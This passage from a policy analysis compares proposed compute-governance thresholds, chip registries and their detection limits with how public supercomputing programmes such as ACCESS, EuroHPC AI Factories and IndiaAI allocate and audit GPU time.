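MIRI's draft applies to any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building would be enough. The draft also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Ten H200s exceed that limit, at 141 gigabytes each, although they are only as fast as ten H100s.

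Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s to fit their proposed limits on training. Countries would have to report training runs above 10²² operations and ban those above 10²⁴. Running at half their 8-bit speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the lower limit and about two years to reach the higher one. Few individuals own that many. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) repeats these figures.

Other proposals set much higher thresholds. Koopmanschap and Barten list licensing thresholds of 10¹⁷ operations per second in a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and 10¹⁸ in Aguirre's plan. These equal about 100 and 1,000 H100s running at 16 bits. A fourth plan, by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, would prohibit training above 10²⁵ operations but sets no threshold for cluster size.

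Epoch AI estimated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. It also attributes about 852,000 H100-equivalents to the cloud company CoreWeave and about 550,000 to the AI developer xAI. Koopmanschap and Barten put the world total at 20.2 million chips, which fits these figures if the unit is H100-equivalents. In that case, these seven companies would own about 78 per cent, which is more concentrated than the invented example in which 20 buyers held 80 per cent.

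All the proposed thresholds would reach those seven. They differ in how many of the other owners they would add. About 4.5 million H100-equivalents remain, so at most 4,500 other owners could have 1,000 each:

| Proposal | Oversight starts at about | Training it would prohibit | Most owners it could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | 1,000 H100s | Above 10²⁷ operations | 4,500 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 100 H100s | Above 10²⁷ operations | 45,000 |
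| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100s | Above 10²⁴ operations | 280,000 |

These are calculated upper limits, and the real numbers must be far lower. Dozens of smaller cloud companies may own most of the Nvidia compute that Epoch AI does not attribute to a named group. The proposals also count clusters, while Epoch AI counts owners. Epoch AI does not track where the chips are, and it lists rented chips under the cloud company that rents them out.

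Data on clusters are too sparse to fill the gap. MIRI forecast how quickly countries could register most chips by extrapolating from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Pilz, Sanders and colleagues. Their dataset of over 500 systems covers an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the total. It excludes systems with less than 1 per cent of the performance of the leading system at the time, so it contains very little information about clusters of 16 chips. Epoch AI has since retired the dataset.

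A low threshold also exposes more people to surveillance. MIRI's full plan would track researchers as well as chips, and Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse it. They argue that uncontrolled development of superintelligence would concentrate power even more, and suggest narrow legal authority and supervision by several countries as safeguards. Their argument will persuade only readers who share their forecast. A government that only wants to stop smuggling could run a much less intrusive registry that records chips' serial numbers, owners and countries, but not researchers or their work.

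### Chips that nobody registers

A registry that starts with new chips leaves out those already sold. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to mainland China in 2024 and 2025, mostly through server assemblers and smaller Asian cloud companies. These chips are therefore probably in the fifth of the world's compute that is hardest to inspect, and their holders have the least reason to register them.

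Manufacturers could add location checks to some older chips through a software update, but owners can refuse the update. Scher and colleagues suggest bundling the checks with essential security fixes. This might work on an ordinary company that wants its systems patched, but it would probably fail against a government, which could do without the fixes or defeat the chip's security.

Authorities would have to find the remaining chips some other way. Under MIRI's plan, countries would be monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Bringing clusters between 16 and 100 under monitoring would take up to two years.

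The timetable is based on how visible the sites are. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably spot a data centre of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which uses around 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 has cooling units that resemble those on a hospital or supermarket, and a cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container. In one test, software that looked for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Sales records and whistleblowers could expose some small sites, though these leave fewer records and employ fewer people who might report them.

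Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips will become impractical before the other parts of an agreement do. Their satellite evidence comes mainly from one open study, and intelligence agencies may do better. They also warn that a government trying to hide a site might conceal even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

### Training on less

If developers learn to train capable models on fewer chips, the threshold has to fall. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a threshold of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year and below two after two years to give the same protection. After three years it would be less than one H100, and a registry would have to cover consumer computers.

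They therefore propose restricting research into more efficient training as well. They admit that this is controversial and normally a bad idea, but argue that the hardware limits would soon fail without it. The argument is strongest for an agreement meant to last decades. Critics can reply that a limit of 16 H100s is very cautious today, since that many chips would need about 500 years to perform 10²⁶ operations at the speed Heim and Egan assume.

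Developers might also spread one training run over many small sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters, or adjustable values, on machines on different continents. It warns that large training runs could become much harder to detect within a decade if such methods continue to improve. To prevent this, MIRI's draft counts chips as one cluster if they work together, wherever they are, or if they are joined by links faster than 25 gigabits per second. This definition covers distributed training runs, but to enforce it, inspectors would have to discover that a few servers in one country were exchanging data with a few in another, when neither group was large enough on its own to appear in the registry.

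## Publicly funded computing time for researchers and small firms

An authority that keeps the chips itself has much less need of a registry. Governments and universities run shared supercomputers for researchers and small companies, most of whom use far less computing power than the thresholds proposed for AI. The operators still know how many hours each project used, because the software that starts each job also records it.

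The main American programme is ACCESS, which the National Science Foundation (NSF) funds to give researchers free use of computers at universities and research centres.

### Four classes of award

ACCESS awards most of this time in credits. One credit buys about an hour on one processor core, and an hour on a GPU costs more, according to ACCESS's *Credit Exchange and Calculator*. Applicants choose among four classes, whose limits appear in ACCESS's *Use credits* and whose paperwork appears in ACCESS's *Prepare Requests*:

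| Class | Limit in credits | Application, besides a CV | Review | Report needed to get more time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | 400,000 | A summary | Any time, usually within two weeks | Up to three pages |
| Discover | 1,500,000 | A summary and one page | Any time, usually within two weeks | Up to three pages |
| Accelerate | 3,000,000 | A summary and three pages | Panel members, usually within two weeks | Up to three pages |
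| Maximize | None | Up to ten pages, plus up to five on how well the code runs | Full panel, twice a year | Up to three pages at each renewal |

Three million credits would run about 340 cores continuously for a year. Larger requests require longer applications, but progress reports are limited to three pages, whether they come from a student who has used 200,000 credits or a physicist renewing a far larger award. A final report is also required for every project.

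ACCESS gets progress reports from projects in the three smaller classes by giving each new project up to half its credits at the start and the rest only after it has reported on its work.

Even a short request can contain checkable figures. The Zwicky Transient Facility's *ACCESS allocation management* gives the example of a team of astronomers who wanted 5,000 GPU-hours to process about 56 million records of how objects vary in brightness. Each record took about a quarter of a second, for a total of 3,889 hours, and the team explained that some of the data needed extra memory, which costs more. The estimate resembles a wartime bill of materials, except that the operator can later compare it with the hours the team used.

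Maximize applicants must provide timings from test runs and describe the other computers available to them, and they can be rejected for leaving out the second. In the earlier vaccine example, officials would have needed information about the laboratory's other computers to notice that it had moved existing work onto its allotted chips. ACCESS does not list this requirement for the smaller classes, where the time at stake is worth less.

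The full panel can read Maximize proposals closely because there are few of them. In one 2024 round, ACCESS received 91 from 58 lead researchers. If the panel recommends much more computing time than the machines can supply, ACCESS cuts the large awards by more than the small ones.

### One grant, one limit

A researcher could try to avoid the full panel by splitting a large project into several small ones. ACCESS limits this by tying projects to research grants. Total credits for one grant cannot exceed the Accelerate limit of three million over the life of the grant. A researcher without a grant can have only one research project, and nobody can move credits between projects.

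Someone with three grants could still hold three projects and nine million credits without review by the full panel. But each project needs its own grant that a funder has already reviewed, and a grant is much harder to get than a shell company.

ACCESS also tightened its identity checks in September 2025 (*Important update*, 2025). Lead researchers and users need an email address from the institution they say they belong to. One user with a mismatched address blocks every new request from the project, so the whole group has a reason to keep its user list accurate. Users must not appear on any of several government lists, including the Entity List, and a lead researcher may not act as a front for someone abroad. The rules also exclude some honest people, because retired and self-employed researchers can no longer take part.

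Companies may apply, but only for work they intend to publish. ACCESS also publishes the title and abstract of each approved project, so other researchers can see what a group said it would do.

A computer's operator may know more about who uses it than any one programme that allocates time on it. Texas A&M HPRC's *ACES Applying for Allocations ACCESS NAIRR TAMUS and TAMU* covers several routes to the university's ACES computer, including ACCESS and the National AI Research Resource, a federal pilot programme for AI research. A group that used both of these routes would appear in two sets of applications, but the operator's log would include all its jobs on ACES.

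### What the log records

Researchers on a shared supercomputer submit their jobs to a scheduler, a program that waits until enough chips are free, starts the job and charges the project's account. Suppose a biology group runs a job on eight GPUs for 30 hours:

| Invented example | What the operator's log records | What only the group can explain |
|---|---|---|
| User | The account and the project charged | Whether the user did the work for someone else |
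| Quantity | 8 GPUs for 30 hours, or 240 GPU-hours | Whether the work needed that much |
| Timing | Start, end, and whether the job failed | Why the group ran it twice |
| Purpose | At most the name of the job or program | The research question and the result |

Some operators let users see one another's consumption. Everyone with access to Discoverer, a Bulgarian supercomputer, can see each project's name, limit and usage, according to *Discoverer Acceptable Use Policy (AUP)* (Kolev, 2026). Users may not charge a job to another project to hide how much they have used. The operator does not routinely inspect users' data, but it monitors network traffic and can examine the content if it has good reason.

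The same rules allow the operator to delete records of individual jobs six months after a project expires. Final reports for ordinary research projects are typically due within six months of the end of the award. An official who received a report on the last day might therefore have little time to compare it with the job records.

A log can also overstate how much useful work was done. Jetstream, a research cloud that accepts ACCESS credits, advises teachers to greatly overestimate the time a course will need, because students leave their virtual machines running. The log would accurately record hours when nobody was using the machines.

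### European and Indian start-ups

Europe and India have similar programmes for companies. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which manages the European Union's share of public supercomputers, offers free time at centres called AI Factories. The IndiaAI Mission, a government programme, subsidises GPUs that private cloud companies own.

| Route | GPU-hours | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| AI Factories, Playground | 5,000 | First come, first served, in two working days |
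| AI Factories, Fast Lane | 10,000 to 50,000 | First come, first served, in four working days |
| AI Factories, Large Scale | 50,000 to 2.4 million | Expert review, two weeks after a cut-off date |
| IndiaAI, small request | Under 5,000 | Automatic, once officials have verified the user |
| IndiaAI, large request | Over 5,000 | Committee, monthly |

The European sizes come from IT4Innovations' *Access to the EuroHPC JU supercomputers* (2025) and the Indian ones from the IndiaAI portal. The largest European award is about a thirtieth of the 70 million H100-hours that Heim and Egan calculated a training run of 10²⁶ operations would need.

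A company on the smallest European access route submits a brief application and does not compete on merit, according to EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025). Like all AI Factory users, it must still file a report when its computing time ends, under the conditions in EuroHPC JU's *FAQs*. IZUM, which operates the Slovenian machine Vega, gives users three months to file the report, according to its guide *EuroHPC access*.

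India requires a detailed project proposal even for requests it approves automatically. The Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026) argues that the subsidy removes a financial barrier but creates an administrative one, because officials must vet applicants for a limited supply. It also notes that users have no duty to share the models they build. In *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026), Omprakash Subbarao, who runs a research company at the Indian Institute of Science, says that allocating compute first come, first served would favour institutions already good at writing proposals. He would give some researchers a basic amount of compute with very little paperwork and let start-ups earn more by showing results.

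A company might also be able to stay under the Indian threshold by splitting a large request into smaller ones. If it requested 4,900 GPU-hours every month, it would receive 58,800 in a year without going to the committee, unless IndiaAI adds up repeated requests. The portal's published answers include no such rule.

By August 2026 the government had approved 237 projects and 9.3 million GPU-hours, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). That averages about 39,000 hours per project, enough to run four or five GPUs for a year.

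Private companies own the Indian GPUs, so the government relies on them to measure usage. Under the 2024 tender, the government pays for the services that approved projects use, up to the approved subsidy, according to Business Standard's *Govt invites bids to empanel AI infra providers under Rs 10,372cr mission*. A cloud company could therefore earn more by overstating the hours used. A user who pays 60 per cent of the bill has good reason to object, but a fully subsidised user does not. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* reports that companies building foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind many AI products, get the full subsidy.

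### Hours that nobody used

ACCESS projects forfeit unused time when their award ends, and a Maximize group that leaves a lot unused must explain why and may get less the next time. Discoverer treats significant underuse without a justification as misuse. These rules free capacity for others, but they give a group that has fallen behind a reason to run unnecessary jobs before the deadline. British departments had a similar incentive when officials based their steel allocations on past consumption.

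India's problem is weak demand for GPUs. A senior official told Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now" (*Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms*, 2026). The government is likely to encourage the cloud companies to sell computing time worldwide at commercial rates.

The spending figures are consistent with this. The mission had a budget of ₹20 billion for 2025–26 and had spent about ₹2.6 billion by the end of December, nine months into the financial year, according to Hindustan Times' *Parl panel flags delays and underutilisation of funds in AI, chip schemes*. But the budget covers computing, datasets and other work, and the ministry blamed the low spending on the mission's early stage.

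The programme's 38,000 GPUs could supply about 333 million GPU-hours a year, and the 9.3 million approved hours are less than 3 per cent of that. The remaining capacity was not necessarily idle, because the approved total may leave out the foundation-model projects, which the government listed separately, and the cloud companies can sell spare time to other customers.

In its latest bidding round, the government plans to buy five years of time on 10,000 new GPUs, or up to 438 million GPU-hours, and allocate it to applicants. Under the earlier terms, the government paid nothing for unused hours. It will now pay for time in advance, so it will have much more reason to monitor use.

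### Bitcoin and Token Factory

Discoverer's rules ban cryptocurrency mining, military work and the resale of access. Mining is tempting on a free machine because users can profit even when the coins are worth far less than the computing time. In 2014 the NSF's inspector general reported that a researcher had used more than $150,000 of computing time at two universities to produce bitcoin worth between $8,000 and $10,000.

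A dispute over permitted use in India was harder to settle. Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, trained a model with 105 billion parameters on subsidised GPUs. In November 2026 it launched Token Factory, a commercial service that also offers Chinese models such as DeepSeek. Aryan (2026) reported in *Sarvam hosting China AI models doesn't violate India AI Mission* that critics asked whether Sarvam had misused public support. Pratyush Kumar, a co-founder, replied that the service ran on GPUs the company had obtained without government support, according to CIOL's *Sarvam AI Defends Foreign Model Hosting, Says Token Factory Uses Private GPU*.

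According to Asianet Newsable's *Govt Finds No Misuse of IndiaAI Mission Support Given to Sarvam AI*, S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the technology ministry, said the ministry saw no misuse. He based this on "what Sarvam has told us" and on people's experience. IndiaAI says it carries out regular audits, but Krishnan did not cite one in that statement. The companies that supplied the subsidised GPUs could offer stronger evidence from their network traffic records.

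The rule on what the subsidy covers is also unclear. According to NDTV's *No Misuse Of IndiaAI Support By Sarvam AI*, Krishnan said that support had so far covered only training. Outlook Business had reported that the 40 per cent subsidy also covered running finished models. If so, a company might have been allowed to run a commercial service on subsidised chips.

### Who keeps the machine

Public operators can get detailed information from small users mainly because they keep the machines in their own buildings. The operators measure usage themselves, so users have to explain only the purpose and the results. They can also cut off access immediately. Discoverer's operator can cancel a running job, suspend an account, or consider past misuse when the same group applies again. Because the time is free or cheap, most users are willing to write a three-page report to get more of it.

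Tight control over supply can make a computing service less useful. A consultant told Singh that India's seven-day limit on GPU leases creates "real operational risk" for companies adapting a model to their own data, because their work may take longer than a week.

A commercial cloud company also keeps control of its machines, measures each customer's use and can close an account quickly. But its customers pay full price and can move to a competitor that requires less reporting. Suspending a customer over a late report would cost the company revenue and might breach a contract, so it has little reason to demand such reports unless the law requires every provider to do so.

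A company that sells chips outright lacks these advantages because it has no usage log, usually cannot switch the chips off and has already received its money. It could copy ACCESS by delivering half an order and holding back the rest until the buyer reports on the first half. That would give the buyer a reason to report, but someone would still have to visit the site to check the report. After the final delivery, the seller would have nothing left to withhold.
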